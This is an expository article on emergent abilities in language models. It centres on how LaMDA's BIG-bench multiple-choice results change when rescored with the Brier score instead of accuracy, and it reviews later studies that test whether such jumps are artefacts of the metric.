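# LaMDA's emergent abilities on BIG-bench and their rescoring with the Brier score

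## Emergent abilities and two ways to score a multiple-choice answer

An emergent ability of a language model is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Language models are programs that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and developers usually build them in families of different sizes with much the same design. In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that on some tests the models in a family did no better than guessing until one of the largest sizes, which did far better. Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark of more than 200 language tasks that appeared in 2022, and many of those involved LaMDA, a family of models from Google.

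Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. As part of their evidence, they rescored LaMDA's answers to multiple-choice questions with the Brier score instead of marking them simply right or wrong.

### What counts as emergent

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if the small models in a comparison lack it and the large ones have it. The idea is adapted from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. When models are tested by prompting, they see a few solved examples and then a new question, without further training. An ability is emergent in these tests if performance stays near random up to some scale and then rises well above random. Scale can mean the number of parameters (the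 adjustable numbers inside a model) or the amount of computation used to train it.

One of their examples is a set of BIG-bench arithmetic problems, with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation and then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA's rose sharply at 68 billion.

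Schaeffer and colleagues describe emergent abilities as sharp, meaning that they seem to go from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictable, meaning that nobody can tell beforehand at what model size this will happen. Either property can occur without the other. A gradual rise may start at a size nobody expected, and someone with the right evidence may be able to foresee a sharp one. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) give an example of a predictable sharp rise in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* They trained a small neural network on BIG-bench results and had it predict results they had held back. "Modified arithmetic", a task on the emergent list of Wei and colleagues, was among the easiest to predict. They guess that the network's training data already included the same jump in other model families, or in runs with a different number of solved examples.

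The label "emergent" also involves some judgement. Two of the 2022 paper's co-authors went through 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, and they admit that "near-random" has no precise boundary. Wei, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, counts 67 emergent tasks from BIG-bench. The jump first came with GPT-3 or LaMDA on 25 of them, and with PaLM, a later and larger family of Google models, on the other 42. A task also has no fixed model size at which it emerges. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, at 137 and 175 billion parameters, stayed near random while a PaLM model of 62 billion did not. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

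### BIG-bench and the LaMDA family

BIG-bench is short for the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), 450 authors from 132 institutions built it, with tasks on subjects from linguistics and childhood development to physics and social bias. They meant it to be too hard for the models of the day, and the best models of 2022 averaged below 20 on a scale where human experts would come close to 100. It is useful in the dispute over emergence mainly because it holds results for whole families of models on the same tasks, often under several metrics, including the Brier score.

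When Wei and colleagues, and later Schaeffer and colleagues, discuss "LaMDA" results on BIG-bench, they almost certainly mean Google's BIG-G models, not the LaMDA chatbot. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a family of dialogue models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters, which they trained on public dialogue and other web text and then fine-tuned for conversation. They note that LaMDA can serve as a general language model before the fine-tuning. The Google family in the BIG-bench records is called BIG-G, and Ye and colleagues describe it as covering a much wider range of sizes, from 2 million to 137 billion parameters. The two descriptions agree on the largest size, a training corpus of about 2.8 trillion tokens, and two specific design choices (gated-GELU activations and relative attention).

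Wei and colleagues list thirteen LaMDA model sizes: 2.1, 17, 57, 134, 262 and 453 million parameters, then 1.1, 2.1, 3.6, 8.6, 29, 69 and 137 billion. Only three are above 10 billion, where LaMDA's jumps tend to occur. The largest models were also trained on more text. The 29-billion model was trained on 132 billion tokens, the 69-billion model on 292 billion and the 137-billion model on 674 billion. From the 29-billion model to the largest, the parameter count grows less than fivefold while training computation grows about 24-fold. Plotting results against parameters compresses that increase in computation into a short stretch of the axis, so any curve looks steeper there than it would if plotted against computation.

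### How a model answers a multiple-choice question

BIG-bench's default format gives the question, lists each option after the word "choice", and ends with "Answer:". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) shows an example that asks for the first president of the United States and offers Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson. The options have no letters, so the answer has to be the full text of one of them.

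The model need not write anything, though. As Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scaling Language Models*, the evaluator can have it compute the log-probability of each listed option as a continuation of the prompt, and the option with the highest value counts as its answer. An option usually has several tokens, and the simplest method adds up their log-probabilities:

log P(option) = Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens of the option)

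Each extra token adds a negative log-probability to an option's total, so longer options tend to score lower regardless of merit. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes this bias and some corrections for it.

To get probabilities that sum to 1 over the options, the evaluator exponentiates each log-probability and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. If Washington gets a log-probability of −1, Obama −3 and Jackson −4, the exponentials are 0.368, 0.050 and 0.018, and the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Both scores below use probabilities calculated this way.

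### The multiple-choice grade

The multiple-choice grade gives a question 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, and then averages over the N questions of the task:

grade = (1/N) Σ [1 if the correct option has the highest probability, else 0]

This score is the same as accuracy. Its chance level, the expected score from guessing, is 1/C for questions with C options, which is 0.5 for two options and 0.25 for four. The size of the correct option's lead in probability doesn't affect the score. Washington scores 1 with a probability of 0.84, and would also score 1 with 0.34 if the other two options had 0.33 each.

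### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for checking weather forecasts that come as probabilities. Write p for the probability the model gives an option, and y for the right answer, with y = 1 for the correct option and y = 0 for every other one. The Brier score is the squared distance between the two, summed over the C options and averaged over the N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (over questions) Σ (over options) (y − p)²

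A lower Brier score is better. A model scores 0 if it always puts full confidence in the correct option, and 2 if it always puts full confidence in a wrong one. The presidents example scores about 0.04. Unlike the multiple-choice grade, the Brier score is continuous, so a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in the score.

Schaeffer and colleagues also mention that the Brier score is strictly proper, which means that only stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score. To check this for two options, suppose the first is correct with probability q and the model gives it probability p. The expected score is then 2q(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)p². Its slope in p is 4(p − q), so the minimum is at p = q.

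The chance level for this score belongs to a model that gives every option the same probability, 1/C. The correct option then contributes (1 − 1/C)², and each of the C − 1 wrong ones contributes 1/C²:

(C − 1)²/C² + (C − 1)/C² = (C − 1)/C

That is 0.5 for two options, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five.

Published Brier scores do not all follow this convention, and a reader who confuses the conventions will misjudge which models beat chance. With two options, the two squared terms are equal, so many people keep only one, (1 − p)², which lowers the chance level to 0.25. The documentation for *brier_score_loss*, a function in the programming library scikit-learn, shows scores of 0.0375 and 0.075 for the same four forecasts, with and without halving the sum. The lm-evaluation-harness, a tool for testing language models, uses the full sum. Some papers also flip the sign so that higher is better on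 a graph, as Schaeffer and colleagues do when they illustrate their argument.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) infer that the BIG-bench Brier scores plotted for LaMDA in the mirage paper are sums divided by the number of options, because the smallest model scores 0.25 on a task about Swahili and English proverbs. Without that division, the chance level is 0.5 even for a two-option task, so a score of 0.25 would put a model of 2 million parameters far ahead of guessing on a task where LaMDA supposedly gains its ability only at large sizes. The inference is plausible. If it is correct, the chance levels for those plots are 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and 0.16 for five.

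### Five models on one question

For example, five models of increasing size might assign probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60 to the correct option on the same two-option question.

| Probability of the correct option | Grade | Squared error (1 − p)² | Summed Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
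| 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Chance level | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The grade rises from 0 to 1 between the third and fourth models, whose probabilities differ by only 0.02. The squared error falls with each model and falls most between the last two, which have the same grade.

A real task's grade is an average over many questions, so all-or-nothing grading of each question makes a jump possible but doesn't guarantee one. The average also jumps if the questions all cross the halfway mark at about the same model size, but it climbs gradually if they cross at widely different sizes.

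The Brier score has its own weakness, because it also depends on the model's confidence. Du and colleagues compare two models that ignore the question, on a four-option test where each position is correct equally often. One always puts all its probability on the first option and scores 1.5. The other spreads its probability evenly and scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, though neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Overconfidence can also hide a real ability. A model that gets 60 per cent of two-option questions right, but always puts 0.99 on its choice, has a Brier score of about 0.78, much worse than chance.

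### What the BIG-bench authors had already seen

Researchers questioned the metric before the mirage paper came out. Schaeffer and colleagues credit the BIG-bench team with noticing that accuracy on a task could jump while cross-entropy did not, and with suggesting that the metric might be partly responsible. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so it reflects increases in that probability long before the right answer becomes the most probable one.

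Wei and colleagues repeated the check on six BIG-bench tasks that they considered emergent for LaMDA, three of them multiple-choice. Cross-entropy improved on all six, including at model sizes where accuracy was close to random, which suggests that the small models were making progress that accuracy didn't capture. One of the six tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so its curve may be noisy.

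Wei and colleagues also plotted the wrong options for the multiple-choice tasks. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together at first and diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. They attributed the shared movement to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. On two-option questions, a model that assigns a probability of 0.999 to a randomly chosen option has an average cross-entropy of about 3.45. A model that always assigns 0.5 to each option has a cross-entropy of 0.69, though it is no better at finding the answer. Some of the smooth improvement in cross-entropy while accuracy stays flat may therefore come from less extreme probabilities. Wei and colleagues still called the six tasks emergent because they could not predict from the cross-entropy curves the model size at which accuracy would start to rise.

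## How LaMDA's answers were rescored and what changed

Wei and colleagues saw cross-entropy improve on six LaMDA tasks while accuracy stayed flat, and still called the tasks emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Brier score and drew the opposite conclusion. Their argument about LaMDA has three premises, though they don't set them out as a list:

1. On some BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumps as the models get larger.
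2. On the same tasks, the Brier score of the same outputs improves smoothly.
3. A jump that appears under one score and not under another belongs to the score, not to the models.

Anyone with the BIG-bench records can check premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is a principle about what scores mean, so someone could accept all the data and still reject it.

### The rescoring

Schaeffer and colleagues chose LaMDA because its outputs are available through BIG-bench. For most other model families with claimed emergent abilities, outsiders could see only the published results.

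"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" selects tasks on which LaMDA seemed to gain an ability suddenly under the multiple-choice grade, then rescores them with the Brier score, which was already one of BIG-bench's metrics. It plots both sets of scores against model size and reports that the emergent abilities disappeared under the Brier score. The models' outputs stayed fixed, so any difference between the two sets of curves has to come from the scoring.

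They don't name the tasks or say how many there were, in either the text or the figure's caption, though one is the Swahili and English proverbs task, from which Du and colleagues inferred the scale of the plotted scores. They also don't explain how they decided that a task showed an emergent ability, whether by a formula, by Wei's hand-made list or by eye. They give no measure of smoothness for the Brier curves, so readers have to judge it from the plots, which is hard with so few LaMDA sizes in the range where the jumps occur.

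Premise 1 is fairly safe anyway, because Wei and colleagues also found jumps in LaMDA's accuracy. Premise 2 is plausible, but the only published support for it is a picture.

The authors also selected tasks because the grade jumped, which slightly biases the comparison, since some of those jumps may be partly luck. On a task with 32 two-option questions, a model that guesses has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a lucky result can look like the start of an ability. A lucky jump will tend to shrink under any second score that isn't affected by the same luck, even if the choice of metric didn't cause the jump. The effect is small on tasks with many questions, but without the list of tasks nobody can tell how many tasks had few questions.

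### Why an average over many questions can jump

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the multiple-choice grade as "akin to a step function". That is right for a single question, but a task's average score jumps only if the answers to many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size.

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares the situation to an athlete learning to clear a 1-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, especially if the jumps are consistent. If every jump is within a centimetre of the average, a small gain in average height turns near-certain failure into near-certain success. For an erratic athlete with the same average, the success rate rises much more gradually.

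The equivalent of height for a two-option question is the log-odds of the correct option, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. The log-odds are 0 when the two options are equally probable and positive when the correct one leads. Suppose that a model's log-odds follow a normal distribution over the questions of a task, with mean m and standard deviation s (the spread). The model gets a question right when the log-odds are above 0, so

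accuracy = Φ(m / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares a narrow spread with a wide one. The numbers are made up for illustration and don't come from LaMDA. The squared error is (1 − p)², averaged over the questions, with a chance level of 0.25.

| Mean log-odds | Accuracy, spread 0.1 | Squared error, spread 0.1 | Accuracy, spread 1 | Squared error, spread 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
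| 0 | 50% | 0.251 | 50% | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 0.226 | 54% | 0.273 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 0.203 | 58% | 0.253 |

The squared error falls by similar amounts in the two cases, 0.048 and 0.040, but accuracy rises by 48 points in one and by 8 in the other. So a smooth, modest improvement in the Brier score is compatible with a jump in accuracy, but only if the questions are clustered near the tipping point. With a spread of 0.1 and a mean of 0, about two thirds of the questions have a probability between 0.475 and 0.525 for the correct option, which means the model has hardly any preference on most of the task.

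If the log-odds have a spread of 1 across questions, accuracy reaches 84 per cent only when their mean reaches 1. By then the squared error has fallen from 0.293 to about 0.125, a drop that would be easy to see on a graph. The Brier score can therefore test the metric explanation, because a large jump in accuracy on questions with widely spread log-odds should normally show up in the Brier score too.

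Accuracy can also jump when the log-odds become less spread out, even if their mean doesn't change. If the mean stays at 0.1 while the spread shrinks from 1 to 0.1, accuracy rises from 54 to 84 per cent, but the squared error falls only from 0.273 to 0.226. Wei and colleagues thought that larger models were giving less extreme probabilities, which would be a change of this kind. The distribution of LaMDA's log-odds just before and after each jump would help show which kind of change happened, but Schaeffer and colleagues don't report it.

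### A formula for jumps

Besides LaMDA, the authors surveyed BIG-bench as a whole to see which metrics produce emergent abilities. For that they needed a way to find jumps automatically, and they borrowed a formula from the BIG-bench team. With a family's results in order of model size, the emergence score is

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps)

where a step is the difference between one model's result and the next. The sign is positive if the highest result belongs to a larger model than the lowest result does. The denominator is roughly the size of a typical step, so the score is high when the total change is large but most steps are tiny.

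*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) explains that the BIG-bench team called this measure "breakthroughness" and paired it with a second, linearity. Linearity has the same numerator but divides by the square root of the mean squared step. One big step raises a mean far more than a median, so a jump lowers linearity. Three invented curves, each with a range of 0.40, illustrate both measures.

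| Curve | Results, smallest to largest model | Emergence score | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late jump | 0.25, 0.26, 0.27, 0.26, 0.27, 0.65 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Steady climb | 0.25, 0.33, 0.41, 0.49, 0.57, 0.65 | 5 | 5 |
| One freak result | 0.25, 0.26, 0.65, 0.27, 0.26, 0.27 | 40 | 1.6 |

The emergence score separates the late jump from the steady climb, but it gives a single outlier the same score of 40 as a lasting jump. It is also very sensitive to the small steps: if the small models' results differed by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the late jump would score around 400. If more than half the steps were exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that a high score only suggests emergence.

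Either measure would have been a better check on LaMDA's Brier curves than judging them by eye. The paper could have reported both measures for each task, before and after rescoring.

### The survey of metrics

Each BIG-bench task has one preferred metric, and Schaeffer and colleagues count 39 different metrics in all. By the emergence score, at most 5 of them show possible emergent abilities. These include multiple-choice grade, exact string match (1 if the model's text matches the target exactly, otherwise 0) and ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures the overlap between the model's text and reference texts.

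"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" then turns to Wei's hand-annotated list, where emergent abilities appear under only 4 preferred metrics. Multiple-choice grade and exact string match account for more than 92 per cent of the cases. The paper takes this as a sign that emergence is associated with particular metrics rather than particular tasks and models.

How much the 92 per cent shows depends on how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics in the first place. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) gives a partial count. It filtered BIG-bench for tasks with a simple format, no sub-tasks, enough examples and a human baseline. That left 67 tasks (not the same 67 as Wei's emergent ones), and 57 of them, or 85 per cent, used multiple choice or exact match. After some early filtering, Ye and colleagues kept only the experiment records whose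 preferred metric was exact string match, the multiple-choice grade or ROUGE-L-Sum, which retained 93 per cent. Their figure counts records instead of tasks and covers three metrics instead of two, so it isn't directly comparable with the 92 per cent.

If 85 per cent is about right for BIG-bench as a whole, then about 85 per cent of emergent abilities would fall under those two metrics even if the metric made no difference. The observed 92 per cent would mean that emergence is roughly twice as common under them as under the rest. That is some evidence for the paper's claim, but much weaker than the 92 per cent figure alone suggests, and it comes from comparing a selected group of tasks with the full list.

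The "5 out of 39" figure has the same problem. Many of the 39 metrics have names that suggest a single task or a small group of tasks, such as "gender_minority_bias_score" and "targets_reached". A metric used on only one or two tasks has little opportunity to show emergence, whether it is smooth or all-or-nothing. Four others, "accuracy", "avg_acc", "mean_accuracy" and "pair-wise-accuracy", are presumably all-or-nothing too. The three metrics named above account for three of the 5, so at least two of these four show no emergence. This seems more likely to be because few tasks use them than because they are smooth.

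The Brier score isn't one of the survey's 39 metrics either, so the survey can't replace the LaMDA rescoring. The rescoring avoids the base-rate problem because it compares two scores on the same task.

### Arithmetic and images

The paper's most detailed evidence concerns GPT-3, which outsiders could query. The paper tested four models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. If each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of L digits is right with probability p^L. For five digits, a rise in p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3 to 59 per cent. GPT-3's accuracy did rise sharply with size on answers of four or five digits, but the same answers improved smoothly under token edit distance, which counts the additions, deletions and substitutions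 needed to correct an answer. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on accuracy, so models had sometimes seemed to lack an ability because the tests were too small to detect it.

This is good evidence about long answers, but it doesn't apply directly to LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks. Grades on those tasks don't depend on multiplying the probabilities of getting separate digits right, and a jump in the grade requires the bunching of questions described above. The BIG-bench team's paper, *Beyond the Imitation Game*, had reported that tasks with sudden breakthroughs often involve "multiple steps or components, or brittle metrics". Schaeffer and colleagues use the multiple-choice cases to argue that multiple steps can't be the whole explanation.

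They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergent abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar jumps with networks that classify handwritten characters or digits when they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can turn smooth improvement into an apparent jump, but LaMDA's own outputs are needed to tell whether that happened with LaMDA.

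### How much the authors claim

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some of the emergent abilities reported earlier appear to be mirages, but they do not claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. They could not query some models, including PaLM, which is a serious gap because most of the emergent BIG-bench tasks on Wei's list first showed the jump with PaLM. They also concede that the best metric may depend on what people care about, which could itself have a threshold.

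The conference version is more cautious than the preprint. The preprint described the choice of metric as "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", while the conference version describes it as "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". The authors also discuss a rival account in which the power law relating size to performance breaks at some scale, so that some abilities really do appear abruptly. In the preprint they presented this account as competing with their own, but in the conference version they allow that both could be true. One figure caption in the conference version still describes the researcher's chosen metrics as creating emergent abilities.

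Their warning about chance contains an arithmetic mistake. They multiply at least 220 tasks by about 40 metrics and about 10 model families and get about a million combinations, a few of which would look emergent by luck. The product is 88,000. Even that is too high, because 40 is roughly the number of preferred metrics in the whole benchmark, and no task uses nearly that many. With one preferred metric per task, there are about 2,200 combinations. Chance is still a concern, because a fluke rate of 1 per cent would produce 22 false cases.

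Later accounts are often less careful than the conference version. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) first say that Schaeffer and colleagues argue emergence might be a mirage. They then state as a finding that underlying metrics such as cross-entropy and token-level probability "follow a smooth, predictable power law across scales". Schaeffer and colleagues assumed a power law only for illustration, and wrote that their explanation didn't require one. The textbook also uses a figure from their paper, but the smooth curves in it show token edit distance, not cross-entropy or probability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, stays closer to the published claim, saying that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported cases.

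## Whether the jump survives the Brier score elsewhere

If the choice of metric explains LaMDA's jumps, a continuous metric should also remove similar jumps in other models and on other tests. Researchers have checked this in several ways. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) conclude that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

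### A threshold in pretraining loss

The most direct challenge comes from Du and colleagues, who trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested each model about every 43 billion training tokens and applied the Brier score. They plotted the results against pretraining loss (the average error in predicting the next token of the training text) instead of model size. The three models fell on the same curve, so at a given loss a small model did about as well as a large one.

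On eight of the twelve tests, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Two of these four are exams with four options per question: MMLU, with 14,042 questions in English, and C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart. The other two are a set of mathematical word problems in English and its Chinese translation, where the model has to write the answer.

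Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. That probability started to rise at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score improved before that point but was still no better than 0.75, the score of a uniform guess over four options, so Du and colleagues don't count the early improvement as progress on the task.

### How a Brier score can improve without any learning

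Suppose a model has learned nothing that helps it answer a four-option question, but gives a probability of 0.7 to an option picked at random and 0.1 to each of the others. A quarter of the time it picks the correct option, and its Brier score is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. The rest of the time its score is 0.9² + 0.7² + 2 × 0.1² = 1.32. The average is 1.02. A model that gives 0.25 to every option scores 0.75. Both models are right 25 per cent of the time, if the second breaks ties at random. If a family of models moved gradually from the first behaviour to the second, its Brier score would improve smoothly without the models learning anything about the answers.

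Multiplying out the squares shows why. For each question,

Brier score = 1 + (sum of the squared probabilities) − 2 × (probability of the correct option)

The sum of the squared probabilities measures only confidence. With four options, it ranges from 0.25 for a uniform guess to 1 for complete certainty. In the example, it falls from 0.52 to 0.25 while the average probability of the correct option stays at 0.25, so the fall accounts for the whole improvement.

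A Brier score below 0.75 shows that the model gives the correct option more than a quarter of the probability on average, but a model can also do this with a score above 0.75. Du and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that no improvement above 0.75 should count as real. A model that always puts 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of the others scores 1.44 if it is right 25 per cent of the time and 1.15 if it is right 40 per cent of the time. The improvement is real, even though both scores are much worse than the 0.75 of a uniform guess. Their conclusion about MMLU and C-Eval still holds, because they also plotted the probability of the correct option.

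### LaMDA's curves and the chance level

Schaeffer and colleagues plot LaMDA's Brier scores on four tasks without marking a chance level. If Du and colleagues are right that the plotted scores are divided by the number of options, only the largest model beats a uniform guess, even though the scores improve smoothly with model size. In that case the two papers don't really disagree about the curves.

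This fits the finding by Wei and colleagues that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities. Lower confidence would improve the Brier score before the models could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But Wei and colleagues looked at three multiple-choice tasks, which may not be the ones in the mirage paper's plots.

Du and colleagues' reading of the plots is weak evidence on its own, because it relies on a guess about the scale and leaves only one model above chance. That model used 4.6 times as much training computation as the next largest, so one point isn't enough to tell whether the curve rises gradually or jumps. None of the studies discussed here recalculated LaMDA's Brier scores. Someone with the BIG-bench records could settle this by plotting the average probability of the correct option at each model size.

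### A bend or a leap

Even on MMLU, a sceptic can reply that Du and colleagues found a change in slope rather than a jump. They write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2. Their formal definition sets performance, measured relative to chance, to zero above some threshold loss and lets it grow as the loss falls further, but doesn't require it to be high just below the threshold. So their result contradicts the idea that a continuous metric always reveals steady improvement from the smallest models onwards, but it doesn't show an ability appearing all at once.

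The horizontal axes differ too. Schaeffer and colleagues plot LaMDA's scores against parameters, and Du and colleagues plot theirs against loss. For a fixed amount of training text, they relate the two by

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and α are constants. Because the loss falls smoothly with N, a curve that is flat and then rises on one axis will also be flat and then rise on the other. Its steepness will change, however. The difference in axes therefore matters for claims about sharpness, but much less for the claim that models stay at chance for a long time.

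A bigger limitation is that the threshold rests on three training runs. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on up to 500 billion tokens each, but all stayed close to chance on the four tests. The open Pythia and LLaMA models couldn't provide a check either, because the largest Pythia model doesn't beat chance on MMLU and LLaMA's developers didn't release versions from partway through training. Du and colleagues found tipping points on three BIG-bench tasks with their own models, but they don't report Brier scores for those tasks.

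### Scoring only the correct option

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, object that the Brier score depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. They replace it with a score that uses only p, the correct option's share of the probability given to the listed options:

score = −(1 − p)², averaged over the questions

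One study tested 56 open models from 19 families and plotted their Brier scores against training computation. In its version of the score, higher is better. On Persian-QA, a BIG-bench task, the improvement became smooth. On MMLU and BIG-bench arithmetic, the score still rose sharply after a long flat stretch.

Overconfidence still affects the Brier score. A guesser that puts a probability of 0.7 on a random option has an average squared error of 0.63, against 0.56 for a uniform guess. So the smooth curve on Persian-QA could come partly from models becoming less overconfident.

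Wu and Lo's appendix gives sceptics better evidence. It uses the raw probability of the correct option, without dividing by the total for the listed options. On this measure, scores still rose sharply on MMLU but not on arithmetic, so the jump in arithmetic depends on which of the two continuous scores one uses. But raw probability is a poor measure of whether models are getting better at choosing between options, because it tracked accuracy less closely and also rises when a model merely learns what sort of text belongs in an answer, such as a number after an equals sign. MMLU is the stronger counterexample because its jump appeared under both of Wu and Lo's scores and under the ordinary Brier score in Du and colleagues' models.

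### Easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo sorted the questions by difficulty to find out why scores stay flat before they rise. They split the questions into ten equal groups based on each question's average score across all the models below the point where accuracy starts to rise sharply. On the hardest questions, performance got worse with scale and then better. On the easiest, it got better, then worse, then better again, with the last upturn at about the point where overall accuracy started to rise sharply. Until then, the two trends roughly cancelled out.

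They explain the results on hard questions by suggesting that models learn something misleading first. One question asks where heat "doesn't flow" under the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave a probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation, and 0.18 to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". For the easy questions, they point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

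Luck may explain part of the pattern. The small models used to define which questions are easy also supply the early part of the curves, so some "easy" questions may just be ones they guessed right. One question in the easiest group asks how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The smaller models' average probabilities for options A to D were 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, which looks more like a bias towards early letters than knowledge of history. If confidence rises and then falls with scale, lucky guesses will score better and then worse, and unlucky guesses will do the reverse.

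Some individual results look like luck. When asked what people make from cacao seeds, Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters gave "chocolate" probabilities of 0.37, 0.71 and 0.32. But luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because Wu and Lo didn't find these opposing trends on three tasks where performance improves steadily with scale. Luck also doesn't explain the sharp rise that follows.

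### Forecasting the rise from the two trends

Wu and Lo used the opposing trends to build a forecasting method, which they call Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Split the questions into easy, medium and hard groups, using only models below the threshold.
2. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group's scores and a quadratic to the hard group's, and extend both curves to larger models.
3. Average the two curves to forecast the overall score.
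4. Convert the forecast into accuracy, using the nearly linear relation between the two among the smaller models.

Slice-and-Sandwich forecast the rise in accuracy on MMLU, while a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) fitted directly to accuracy missed it. On arithmetic, the sigmoid did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. The most striking case is a BIG-bench task on analogies, where accuracy was declining slightly before the threshold. Slice-and-Sandwich forecast a rise there, though a somewhat too large one, while the sigmoid gave a flat line.

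These were not real forecasts, because Wu and Lo picked each threshold by hand after seeing where accuracy rose. Somebody working in advance wouldn't know how close the threshold was. They also chose the shapes of the curves after seeing the trends. A quadratic fitted to scores that fall and then level off has to rise eventually, so the predicted upturn is partly built into the method. Higher-degree polynomials forecast badly, and on MMLU the fifth-degree version failed when Wu and Lo ended the training data somewhat earlier. The results suggest that flat accuracy can hide useful information, but the method needs a test on models that didn't exist when Wu and Lo chose the settings.

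### LaMDA's results on written answers

LaMDA's own results include two more possible counterexamples. Both come from tasks where the model writes an answer instead of choosing one, so the Brier score over options doesn't apply.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points to a task that involves transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet. Cross-entropy on this task has a large kink, which Wei says breaks the earlier trend and would be hard to predict. All-or-nothing marking can't have caused the kink, because cross-entropy is continuous.

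The extra training text that LaMDA's two largest models received might have caused the kink, since LaMDA's abilities tend to appear in the same size range. The kink would still be a real change in the models rather than an effect of the metric, but model size may not be its only cause. Separating the effects of size and training would require models of the same size trained on different amounts of text.

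In the other counterexample, Wei and colleagues rescored three written-answer tasks with all of BIG-bench's available metrics, including some that give partial credit for overlap, such as BLEU and ROUGE. Performance still jumped at the same scale. Exact match therefore isn't the only metric that produces jumps, but a metric can give partial credit and still change sharply. In a simulation by Schaeffer and colleagues, ROUGE-L-Sum fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 0.05 to 0.1. The kink in cross-entropy is better evidence against their argument.

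### The same training with different random seeds

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes the effect of changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as a network's starting parameters. Researchers trained small networks to add long numbers, using 200 seeds at each size, and to count, using 250. The addition examples had at most 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. Accuracy could climb steadily with model size or jump, depending on the seed.

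At many network sizes, the training runs split into two clusters, one that could handle the longer problems and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs increased fairly gradually as the networks grew. Someone who trains only one network per size may get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and see a jump, while the average over all the runs changes more smoothly.

The researchers checked whether exact matching had created the clusters, but they didn't use the Brier score. For addition and counting, they used the largest loss on any token of the answer and the smallest probability of any correct token, and the clusters remained. Both measures are continuous, but they depend on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so they are almost as strict as exact matching.

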